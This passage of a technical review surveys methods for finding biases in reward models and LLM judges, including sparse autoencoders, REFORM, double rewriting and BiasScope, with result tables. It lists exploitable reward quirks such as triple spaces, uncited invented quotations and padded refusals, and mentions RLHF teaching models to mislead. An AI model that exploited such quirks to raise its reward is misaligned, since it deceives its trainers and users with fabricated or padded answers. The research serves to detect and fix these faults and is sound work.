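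Some of the surviving patterns may not be biases. Refusing to hand over personal information is often the right response, so a reward model that favours it may be working as intended. Among the ties, answers that mention a house from the Harry Potter books were chosen more often, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise from a particular topic. The search also ran without a target reward model, so it shows only what a model could have learned from data like these.

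Their experiments on classifiers show how large that gap can be. They used a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and edited each of ten patterns out of the text to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten. RoBERTa, a better-trained model with the same design, relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01. On two sets of film reviews, they tested 13 patterns that had passed the statistical screening, and BERT relied on none of them. A candidate from labelled data therefore still needs test pairs and a measurement of R(A) on the target reward model.

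Predicates are more practical than worded features because code gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. When the team asked language models whether a feature was present, the best model agreed with the code 93.9% of the time overall and 84.8% of the time on compound conditions, such as one feature being present without another. A full run on the sentence-pair task, including the edited texts, cost $9.54 in language model fees.

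A predicate search, however, can find only what a line of code can check. A predicate could easily test for triple spaces between words or the phrase "Hope this helps!", but not for made-up content, because detecting that requires knowledge of the world. Reward models may well have more biases that code can't check than a predicate search would suggest.

### Features inside the network

The searches so far treat the target as a closed box. With a reward model whose weights are public, researchers can also look at its *activations*, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token as it reads. Single numbers in these lists are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It takes the activations h at one layer and computes

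f = ReLU(W h + b)  and  ĥ = D f + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than h, and each entry fᵢ records how strongly one internal feature is active. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations poorly, and the second for using many features at once. With a suitable λ, only a few features are active on any token, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as web addresses or apologies. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and describes what they share.

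In July 2024, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann applied this method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of its layers. To find the features that affected the score, they took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score differences and estimated the effect of removing each feature as −fᵢ · ∂r/∂fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and r is the reward. They used these estimates to narrow the list to 300 features, then removed those one at a time to measure the actual change. Riggs estimates that removing all 32,000 individually would have taken about 100 times as much computation.

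One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know". Removing that feature raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. On a prompt written so that "I don't know" was the right answer, the reward model scored it below the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Other features responded to web addresses, which the model penalised heavily, and to a closing "Thank you. No problem!", which raised the score of a correct answer. An answer that told the user they were right and apologised for being wrong scored much higher than one that simply stated the truth.

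These results identify features and give evidence that the network uses them, because removing them changes the score. The evidence is incomplete, however. In the apology example, removing three relevant features lowered the score but left part of the advantage, and in the web address example, removing the five strongest features did not eliminate the gap. Riggs also reports features for film titles and famous names that he could not turn into a working test. The search used only the 2,000 most extreme pairs, so it would have missed any feature that matters mainly in ordinary answers.

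It is also unclear whether the autoencoders found anything that a careful reader would have missed. Someone reading high-scoring answers might have noticed the thanks and apologies, and could have tested them with a few edits. Riggs replied that the features help isolate an effect. For example, shortening an answer may also remove its final full stop, and comparing the active features before and after the edit would reveal the second change. Autoencoders may therefore be more useful for checking test pairs than for proposing candidates. Riggs also doubted that the method, as it stood, could find unwanted features across a large dataset without human guidance.

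Later work has automated the labelling. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) ran a reward model on RM-Bench, collected the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe them. It then sorted the features by whether their activation correlated with human preferences. One positively correlated feature responds to calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning, and another to ethical themes such as privacy and respect.

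These labels are much broader than "adds a made-up quotation", and a rewriter would struggle to add "mathematical reasoning" to an answer without changing much else. Labels can also describe a passage's topic without showing why it matters. In *SparseRM* (2025), the features that best separated true from false statements in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B had ready-made labels from a public database, including "Negation or disagreement" and "Concluding or summarizing statements", neither of which shows what the model would reward.

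Sparse autoencoders can also produce candidate features without a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) applies them to human preference data to describe in words what the annotators preferred. Like the predicates, the resulting features are ones a reward model might learn from the data.

Wang and colleagues say they tried sparse autoencoders early in their project with little success. They only remark on this and did not publish an experiment on it, so it is weak evidence against the method, though they did have a reward model and a bias search available.

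### Misjudged answers without a description

Every method so far produces a feature described in words or code. REFORM, introduced in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), instead searches directly for answers that the reward model gets wrong.

To find good answers with undeserved low scores, they start with a language model that already follows human preferences, so that whatever it writes is probably acceptable. It writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, REFORM takes the k most likely next tokens, has the reward model score the unfinished answer with each of them, and chooses the token v that minimises

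r(x, y + v) − α log π(v)

where y is the answer so far, π(v) is the language model's probability for the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. (The preprint prints a plus sign, which with a positive α would favour unlikely tokens and work against fluency.) The result is an answer that a well-behaved model might have written, with its wording steered toward whatever the reward model dislikes. In their illustration, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb becomes "It's DANGEROUS to make a BOMB".

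To find bad answers with undeserved high scores, REFORM reverses the procedure. It trains a language model on the preference data with the labels swapped, so that the model tends to write harmful or unhelpful answers, and then picks the tokens that raise the score. In both cases, REFORM keeps an answer only if its score reverses the original order, for example if the altered good answer now scores below the bad one.

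Tests of REFORM used a Mistral 7B reward model and two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They compared REFORM with random edits and with Jiang and colleagues' rewriting by attribute, measuring whether the altered answer was fluent, whether Google's Gemini still recognised it as good or bad, and whether the reward model misjudged it. REFORM did better than both alternatives on good answers and about as well on bad answers, where the two simpler methods could already find failures. Cost limited the comparison to one attempt per test example. In the ACL conference version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) extend the work to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, aiming to retrain the reward model on its own failures.

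REFORM's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a proposer, so it can use any pattern that changes the score, including one that a language model would never suggest or that has no simple description. It also needs no calls to a large commercial model during the search, whereas Wang and colleagues' pipeline spends most of its budget on them.

The search can still miss biases because it only follows tokens that are likely under the writing model. A preference for triple spaces, for example, might never come up. The search also scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on complete ones, a shortcut that Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge is imperfect in theory.

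The lack of a description is a bigger problem. An altered answer differs from the original in many words at once, and the output doesn't show which of them changed the score. Without a feature A, nobody can build test pairs for it, compute R(A) or check whether the preference also holds on other prompts. The failures can serve as training data, but a developer would have to read them and guess what is wrong with the reward model. A proposer could read them instead, and test pairs could then check its guesses, which would make REFORM the first stage of a pipeline like Wang and colleagues'.

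### What each source needs and returns

The first row of the table shows Wang and colleagues' approach for comparison. "Human labels" means any record of which answer is better or correct.

| Source of candidates | Target's scores or choices | Target's explanations | Human labels | Internal activations | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers sorted by score | yes | no | no | no | A short list of worded features |
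| A judge's explanations of its mistakes | yes | yes | yes | no | A growing library of named biases |
| An explainer trained on the target's scores | yes | no | no | no | Worded reasons for each pair of answers, and a reusable explainer |
| Patterns in labelled answers | no | no | yes | no | Code that detects each feature, with an odds ratio |
| Sparse autoencoder on a reward model | yes | no | optional | yes | Internal features with rough labels and a measured effect on the score |
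| Writing steered by the reward model | yes | no | yes | no | Misjudged answers with no description |

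## What makes a test pair fair evidence about one feature?

Wherever a candidate comes from, the evidence for it is usually a set of test pairs. The pairs are fair evidence only if the two answers differ in the candidate feature and in nothing else that affects the score. But a language model does the editing, and it rarely changes exactly one thing. When its instructions are to add a disclaimer, it may also correct a spelling mistake, smooth a clumsy sentence or make the answer longer. The measured bias strength then has two parts:

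measured R(A) = effect of the feature + effect of everything else that changed

The scores alone don't show how large each part is.

Reward models do respond to such side effects. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five reward models and found problems with length and with the "styles" of particular language models. One of the five is the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Wang and colleagues searched. An edit by GPT-5-mini might therefore change the score partly because it reads like GPT-5-mini's writing.

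Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the rewriter to make a "minimal, targeted" change. The rewriter must keep the answer's approximate length, style and tone, and leave mistakes and harmful content in place unless the feature requires a change. In tests of formatting, it must also preserve the facts and the rest of the formatting.

### Checks on the edited answers

Wang and colleagues checked in several ways how well the rewriters followed these instructions for the 17 final candidates. In the simplest check, GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer had the feature. For 16 of the 17 candidates, it found the feature in between 91.8% and 99.9% of the edited answers. The exception, from the TikTok ideas topic, was "long, multi-sentence bullets or paragraphs instead of short, punchy lines" (B17 in their numbering), which it found in 77.3% of the edited answers.

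GPT-5-mini also scored 493 pairs from each rewriter on a scale of 1 to 10. A 10 meant the edit changed only what was needed to add the feature, and a 1 meant it turned the answer into a different one or failed to add the feature. GPT-5-mini gave a 9 or 10 to 98.8% of its own pairs, 97.2% of Grok 4.1 Fast's and 95.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. It gave a 1 to ten of Haiku's pairs.

In a third check, a language model saw an original answer and its edited version and had to guess which feature the rewriter had added. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how well the guess matched the true description. Of 255 guesses, 93% scored 4 or 5, meaning they were essentially right.

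These results rule out careless editing. They are weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because GPT-5-mini checked some pairs it had edited itself and all three checks depend on what a language model can detect. A correct guess shows that the feature is the most visible difference between two answers, but the guess would probably still be correct if the rewriter had also tidied two sentences. Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces shows that a reward model can react strongly to details that most readers would ignore.

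The presence check also shows that some features were already common in the original answers. For example, 33.1% of the originals on conspiracy theories already affirmed that vigilance "demonstrates responsible skepticism". When the original has the feature, the two answers in a pair differ very little, which pulls the average difference toward zero. The measured strength of such a feature is probably too low.

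### When the rewriters disagree

If each rewriter changed only the feature, the three should produce similar differences in reward. Wang and colleagues compared them on 4,320 edits and found a correlation of 0.53 between GPT-5-mini and Grok, and 0.51 for each of the other two pairings. At 0.51, one rewriter's differences account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's (0.51² ≈ 0.26), though the paper describes the correlation as considerable.

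Even that figure may overstate the agreement about features. All three rewriters start from the same original, so each difference subtracts the same original score. If almost any edit helps a very poor answer more than a good one, the rewriters will agree about which answers gained most, whatever feature they were adding.

The table gives the average bias strength of eight of the 17 candidate features under each rewriter, to show where the rewriters agree and disagree.

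| Feature | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| Quotation from a named official, without a citation | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 |
| Claims to have run a search and reports findings | +2.68 | +0.19 | +0.67 |
| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | +2.22 | +0.42 | +0.24 |
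| Encourages the user to document observations | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 |
| Offers a silent or natural-sound version of each video idea | +3.06 | +2.01 | +0.01 |
| Long, multi-sentence bullets (B17) | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

B17 has the largest strength in the study and the worst agreement. Its 95% confidence intervals extend 0.69 to 0.83 points on either side, so chance can't explain the gap between +6.37 and +0.27. Failed edits can't fully explain it either. Even if they all came from Haiku and Grok in equal numbers, about a third of those two rewriters' answers would lack the feature, which would not shrink a 6-point effect to less than 1. The instructions may have caused the gap, because a rewriter can hardly turn short lines into long, multi-sentence bullets while keeping the answer's length and style the same. Each rewriter would have to choose which instruction to follow less strictly.

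The candidates with the best agreement have descriptions that leave little room for interpretation, such as a set number of spaces. Wang and colleagues also compared the full spread of reward differences for four candidates, which did not include B17. The largest gap between two rewriters' cumulative distributions was 2 to 4 percentage points for triple spaces, and 14 to 16 points for claims that the model learns continuously from its interactions.

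The disagreements also follow a pattern, with GPT-5-mini producing the highest strength of the three for 12 of the 17 candidates and Grok the lowest for 12. By chance, each count would be about six. The average strengths across the 17 are 2.03 for GPT-5-mini, 1.31 for Haiku and 0.80 for Grok. GPT-5-mini may write more pronounced versions of each feature, or its edits may have some other property that Skywork-V2-8B rewards. Either way, a feature's measured bias strength depends partly on which model did the editing.

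B17 fails the significance test that combines the three rewriters' p-values, so using several rewriters screened it out. Using several rewriters can't protect against a side effect that all three share.

### What rewriting itself does to the score

To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answers unedited as the version without the feature, since most of them already lacked it. As a result, only one answer in each pair has been through the rewriter. If the rewriter also makes some other change to every answer it handles, the effect of that change is counted as part of the feature's effect.

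Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, demonstrate the problem in a case with a known answer. They inserted typos into film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should make almost no difference to a reward model, but typos lower the score. They then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began "Great to see some" and scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

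The remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o edits its own rewrite to begin with a vowel again ("It was great to see some"), and the result also scores −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, and comparing them gives a measured effect of 0 for the vowel.

For an original answer y that lacks feature A, let y₁ be the version with the feature added, and let y₀′ be the version that results from taking the feature out of y₁ again. The two estimates are

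single rewrite: r(x, y₁) − r(x, y)

double rewrite: r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀′)

To see why the second one works, suppose that the score is a sum of two parts,

r = f(A, z) + g(ξ)

where z stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for everything it may change by accident, such as typos or phrasing. Then

single rewrite = f(1, z) − f(0, z) + [ g(ξ₁) − g(ξ) ]

double rewrite = f(1, z) − f(0, z) + [ g(ξ₁) − g(ξ₂) ]

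where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the accidental properties after one and two rewrites. The difference f(1, z) − f(0, z) is the effect of the feature, and the bracket is the error. With a single rewrite, the error is the full effect of the rewriter's habits. With two, it averages out to zero, provided that the rewriter's accidental changes are the same on average whether it is adding the feature or removing it. The proof also needs the score to be a plain sum, so that, for example, a typo costs as much in an answer with the feature as in one without it. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions under which the method is guaranteed to work, and do not claim that they always hold.

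In their test, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. Both estimates were nearly right, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted when they made long reviews more likely to be positive. The importance of the second rewrite therefore depends on the texts and on the model that scores them.

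The unintended changes a rewrite makes can greatly affect the scores of ordinary text. For example, the reward model ArmoRM gave 0.117 to an answer about first-person shooter games written without capital letters. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the result scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version makes extra length seem to add 0.038. Comparing the two rewritten versions reduces that to about 0.007, so about four-fifths of the apparent reward for length came from cleaning up the text.

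A similar error could occur in Wang and colleagues' set-up. Five of the six models that wrote the original answers are small, and they wrote at a high temperature, so many answers probably contain awkward passages that a stronger rewriter might smooth out. The rewriter's instructions forbid unnecessary corrections, but so did GPT-4o's in the typo test.

Some evidence suggests that the error is not large. In a separate experiment on formatting, many of the features that the rewriters added lowered Skywork-V2-8B's score. If editing alone always raised an answer's score by several points, few features would have lowered it. Grok's results also include strengths of +0.01 and −0.17, so its edits do not seem to raise scores much by themselves on those topics, unless the features lowered the scores by about the same amount.

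This is only a partial reply, because it would not reveal a bonus of half a point, which is a large share of many of the strengths in the table. Formatting changes might also affect the score so much that they hide the bonus. The bonus may also vary, since tidying helps a clumsy answer more than a polished one.

The second rewrite would also be cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that price, a second rewrite of the roughly 13,000 edited answers in Wang and colleagues' final test would cost around $16, if the answers were about as long as the reviews. The judge would compare the same number of pairs, so the main expense, judge calls, would not increase. Some features don't need a rewriter. A line of code can triple the spaces in an answer or append "Hope this helps!" without changing anything else. *RewardExplainer*'s two-way editing also gives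 some protection, because a bonus for edited text makes the removing test harder to pass.

### A sentence added to a refusal

Even with double rewriting, adding a feature to a short answer can make it much longer. Wang and colleagues print three pairs for each of five randomly chosen features. For three of those features, eight of the nine original answers are refusals or statements that the model can't verify something, and none is longer than two sentences. For example, one user wants confirmation that aircraft trails are a cover story for population control, and the original answer is "I can't help with that." The edited answer adds a sentence suggesting that the user speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which increases the length from 5 words to 18.

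In another pair, a user asks what to tell a police officer to avoid a speeding ticket. The original is again a five-word refusal. The feature is "describes common mistakes or oversights that lead to discovery of the activity", and the edited answer adds 24 words on what gives speeding drivers away, such as abrupt manoeuvres and inconsistent answers. The edited answer is longer, but it is also more responsive and no longer a complete refusal, since a user could read the list of mistakes as advice on what to avoid.

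The reward model may therefore be responding to the extra length, to the shift away from a bare refusal, or to the named feature. Agreement between rewriters doesn't separate these explanations. The mental health suggestion has some of the most consistent strengths in the table (+2.80, +3.20 and +2.46), but all three rewriters had to add a sentence, which made the answer longer. They can't follow the instruction to keep the length approximately the same when the original has five words. Such pairs could still score well with GPT-5-mini, because adding the feature required adding the sentence.

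A second rewrite doesn't help either. Reber and colleagues' method depends on the rewriter making the same accidental changes in both directions. Here, adding the feature makes the answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter again, so the difference in length remains.

The effect may be widespread. A small model might well decline to answer on five of the seven topics that produced final candidates: made-up events, the model's own consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour. Some pairs on these topics avoid the problem. In one, the original answer says that the model can't verify information about a video game, and the edited version presents the same statement as a quotation from the game's developer. The edit adds only a few words, and the invented source is the main change. Edits that insert triple spaces add no words.

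If length is the real cause, the reward model may still be biased, but the bias has been mislabeled. The judge preferred the version without the mental health suggestion in roughly four out of five pairs, so its preferences do differ from the reward model's. But favoring any longer refusal over a bare one is a different fault from favoring mental health advice, and a developer who corrected only the second would leave the first in place. The rewriter could distinguish them with a placebo, adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the same refusal, such as an offer to help with another question. R(A) would then be the difference in reward between the two longer answers. Comparing the strengths for short and long originals would take even less work, because it needs no new edits.

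In one case study, on made-up content, Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to preserve whether the answer refuses or complies. The standard instructions do not include this.

### Length and changed answers in BiasScope

*BiasScope* directly tests how much length matters, although in LLM judges rather than reward models. Inserting biases into the worse answer of each pair made those answers about 31% longer. To remove this difference, *BiasScope* cut the altered answers back to roughly their original length and had two judges compare the pairs again. It did the same for answers altered only to make them longer.

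| Version of the worse answer | Llama judge: errors | Average tokens | Mistral judge: errors | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 183 | 34.7% | 210 |
| With biases inserted | 46.4% | 241 | 54.7% | 276 |
| With biases inserted, then cut | 27.9% | 170 | 36.1% | 196 |
| Made longer | 58.5% | 375 | 65.7% | 426 |
| Made longer, then cut | 24.6% | 175 | 29.9% | 199 |

The inserted biases raised the error rate by 21.5 points for the Llama judge and 20.0 for the Mistral judge. After the extra text was cut, the increases were 3.0 and 1.4 points, or 2.2 on average. *BiasScope* takes this as evidence that the errors do not come only from longer answers. That is true, but about nine-tenths of the increase disappeared with the extra text.

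Cutting is a crude control, and it probably removes too much. It deletes the end of an answer, which may be where the rewriter put the bias, and it can leave a sentence unfinished. In the last row, answers that had only been made longer did 2.5 points worse than the originals on average after the cut. Compared with those answers, the inserted biases still add 3.3 points for one judge and 6.2 for the other. A fair estimate is that 2 to 5 of the roughly 21 points come from something other than length. Length may be a bigger problem in Wang and colleagues' pairs, since adding one sentence to a five-word refusal can more than triple its length.

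An edit can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, in which case a judge that picks it has made no mistake. *BiasScope* checks for this on JudgeBench, its validation set, by having OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B compare the two answers in each pair. The supposedly wrong answer already matched the correct one in 40 of the 610 original pairs (6.6%). After three different biases were inserted, it matched in 157 of 1,838 pairs (8.5%).

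The 1.9-point increase could explain less than a fifth of the 10.8-point rise in errors for the Llama judge on JudgeBench, but up to two-fifths of the 4.5-point rise for the smallest Qwen judge. It matters most for individual candidates, because the loop accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all, and a few corrected answers could produce a small rise.

Selecting pairs for their effect on a judge can also concentrate such faults. To build a harder test set, JudgeBench-Pro, *BiasScope* inserted biases into JudgeBench and kept the 1,341 pairs that another judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong in both possible orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 (12%) because the two answers agreed. The remaining altered answers were only 8.4% longer than the originals, so these pairs are much better controlled for length than those in the main loop. Wang and colleagues' search also selects for whatever changes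 the score, but it has no comparable human review of every pair.

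## Which biases have these searches found?

Wang and colleagues' search on Skywork-V2-8B produced 17 candidate biases from seven of the 20 topics. Ten passed the final test on prompts that the search had not used. The other seven failed because the rise in reward, the judge's preference against the feature, or both were not statistically significant.

The table lists the ten confirmed biases. The paper reports results separately for each of the three rewriters, so the table shows plain averages over the three, along with the lowest and highest bias strength.

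| Topic | Feature | Average R(A) | Lowest to highest R(A) | Average J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency, without a citation | +1.21 | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.13 |
| Model's consciousness | Adds brief clarifications in brackets after technical or abstract terms | +1.72 | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.34 |
| Model's consciousness | Claims to "continuously learn" from interactions or outcomes | +0.79 | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.12 |
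| Politics | Opens by stating that, as an AI, it gives objective analysis without bias | +1.27 | +1.16 to +1.33 | 0.39 |
| Politics | Puts three spaces between words | +1.16 | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Affirms that vigilance shows responsible scepticism | +0.56 | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.22 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.82 | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.21 |
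| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to document observations or gather evidence | +1.21 | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.33 |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds a short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the platform or police | +1.47 | +0.58 to +2.07 | 0.20 |
| Unethical behaviour | Describes common mistakes that lead to discovery | +1.19 | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.34 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the strongest of these biases would raise an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 94%, and the weakest would raise it to about 64%.

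All ten come from the five topics on which a small model might well refuse or hedge. The search confirmed no biases on everyday tasks such as Python debugging, workplace email or school maths. The reward model may agree with the judge more often on such tasks, or the search may have missed biases there. Wang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, writing that the 13 topics without candidates suggest they have not exhausted the search space.

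### Triple spaces between words

The judge rejected triple spaces more often than any other feature on the list, choosing the normally spaced version in about 98% of pairs. Skywork-V2-8B, however, scored the triple-spaced version more than a point higher on average. Wang and colleagues call this their most surprising bias.

The search reached this bias indirectly. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the first candidate in this line was about typos. The table shows the later candidates descended from it, with figures from the small training batch at each step.

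| Step | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contains minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Contains repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Contains extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two features lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. A search that kept only candidates with a positive R(A) would have dropped this line of features at the start. This search has lenient filters, and its Pareto selection also keeps features that the judge strongly dislikes. Because the judge never preferred the answers with repeated words, only a candidate with an equally low J(A) and a higher reward could have removed that feature from the frontier. A variation of that feature involving spacing then raised the reward.

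Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 samples each. The table shows nine of the topics.

| Topic | R(A) for triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| Model's consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Political events and figures | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| Emotional support | +0.20 ± 0.45 |
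| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace email | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

Triple spaces clearly raise an answer's chance of winning on eleven topics, clearly lower it on seven, and have no clear effect on the remaining two (how-to guides and emotional support). If two answers would otherwise have the same score, the one with triple spaces has about a 91% chance of winning on conspiracy beliefs and about a 2% chance on workplace email.

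The effects almost cancel out. Averaged over the 20 topics, triple spaces raise the reward by only 0.07 points, so an audit on an even mix of these prompts would probably have found nothing. This is strong support for searching topic by topic. But the searches were not thorough even within topics. The preference is stronger on conspiracy beliefs and on the model's consciousness than on politics, yet the final list has it only under politics. (Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicates by hand at the end, which might explain the absence.)

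Nobody has explained why the preference for triple spaces varies by topic. Wang and colleagues observe that it usually appears on conversational prompts that call for plain text. But emails and short scientific explanations are plain text too, and triple spaces lower their scores the most. A general preference for longer text can't fully explain the pattern either, because although extra spaces may add tokens, they would do so on every topic.

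The practical harm is also uncertain. None of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces, and they acknowledge that a language model might never learn to use them, because they are so far from its normal writing. They argue that the bias is still worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which behaviours will appear during training.

### Invented details

In the second case, adding invented quotations to answers to questions about events that never happened raised the reward by 1.21 points on average. One user asks whether a newspaper called the *Continental Times* published a correction to a poll only on its website. The original answer says that the model can't provide information about specific articles. The edited answer adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said, "That's false."

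Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one form of a broader preference. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a new feature by hand, in which the answer gives specific invented details and subtly false information about the event without being obviously wrong. This feature raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.52 ± 0.51 points, about twice as much as the quotation alone did. The judge preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

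*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Wang and colleagues speculate that reward models may be one of the causes, because they reward convincing fabrications directly. The team did not test this by training a language model against Skywork-V2-8B.

A search can also find a real bias but describe it too narrowly, as in this case. Training the reward model to penalize uncited quotations would have fixed only part of the problem. Another item on the list, answers that claim to learn continuously, may belong to the same problem, because those answers invent an ability. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the test pairs by hand at the end, even when the statistics are sound.

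### A preference for lists, but only in how-to guides

Before their main search, Wang and colleagues measured seven formatting features in the same reward model to check their method. They used one set of 512 varied prompts from existing datasets and another of 64 synthetic requests for how-to guides.

| Feature | R(A), broad mixture | R(A), how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
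| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Affirmative openings | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Emojis | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

Lists make no measurable difference on the broad mixture but have the largest positive effect on how-to guides. Wang and colleagues describe the results on the broad mixture as roughly consistent with *From Lists to Emojis*, where a reward model of the same Bradley-Terry type also strongly favoured bold text and penalised exclamation marks and emojis.

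These figures show preferences, which are not necessarily faults. The check gives no judge win rates, and a numbered list is often the best way to present the steps of a task, so the reward model may well be right to favour lists in how-to guides.

### What BiasScope found in LLM judges

Wang and colleagues' list comes from one reward model. *BiasScope* covers seven LLM judges and reports many more biases for each. For each judge, the table gives the number of biases *BiasScope* accepted, the error rate on the original JudgeBench pairs, and the average error rate after the rewriter inserted those biases.

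| Judge | Biases accepted | Errors, original pairs | Errors, biases inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3 8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number of biases found falls from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models grow. *BiasScope* attributes this to more stable judgement in stronger models. But the biases added 4.5 points to the smallest model's error rate and 10.1 points to the largest's, perhaps because the smallest model was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

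*BiasScope* presents "novelty bias" and "exact match bias" as representative. Novelty bias is overvaluing new and unusual information. Exact match bias is preferring an answer that matches a source text word for word over another that is equally correct. The list for the smallest judge includes "fictional information bias", a preference for detailed fabrications, especially when the right answer is that the information isn't available. Wang and colleagues found a similar bias in Skywork-V2-8B with a different method.

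Other entries are less convincing. The same judge is apparently biased toward both complex and simple explanations, and toward both novel solutions and familiar techniques. Both biases in a pair could be real on different prompts, as with triple spaces, but the definitions don't state where each applies. Some entries describe mistakes by the judge, which a rewriter couldn't add to an answer as a feature. For example, "algorithm misidentification bias" refers to a case in which the judge mistook two trial division programs for the Sieve of Eratosthenes, another method of finding prime numbers.

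Many of the 14 biases listed for Qwen3 8B overlap. One is length bias, which was already in the library the search started from. Seven others (accuracy, educational value, elaboration, information, explanation, actionable information and educational bias) are all essentially defined as a preference for more detail or explanation. Elaboration bias had the largest effect, raising the error rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, while length bias raised it to 43.5%.

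### Small-model biases and larger judges

*BiasScope* then tested whether biases found in a small judge also affect large ones. The ten biases inserted to build JudgeBench-Pro all came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Five much stronger models judged the 1,178 JudgeBench-Pro pairs and the original JudgeBench pairs.

| Judge | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
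| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average increase is 25.9 points. The *BiasScope* poster at ICLR states that even strong judges have error rates above 50%, which is true of three of the five.

These figures overstate the effect of the biases because the two sets are not comparable. JudgeBench-Pro contains only the altered pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong, about a fifth of the total. This filter selects pairs that are hard for any judge, including some that were hard before they were altered. The experiment did not test the same five models on the unaltered versions of these 1,178 pairs. Without that comparison, it makes it plausible that biases found in a small judge affect larger ones, but it can't show by how much.

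### Six mechanisms in RM-Mistral-7B

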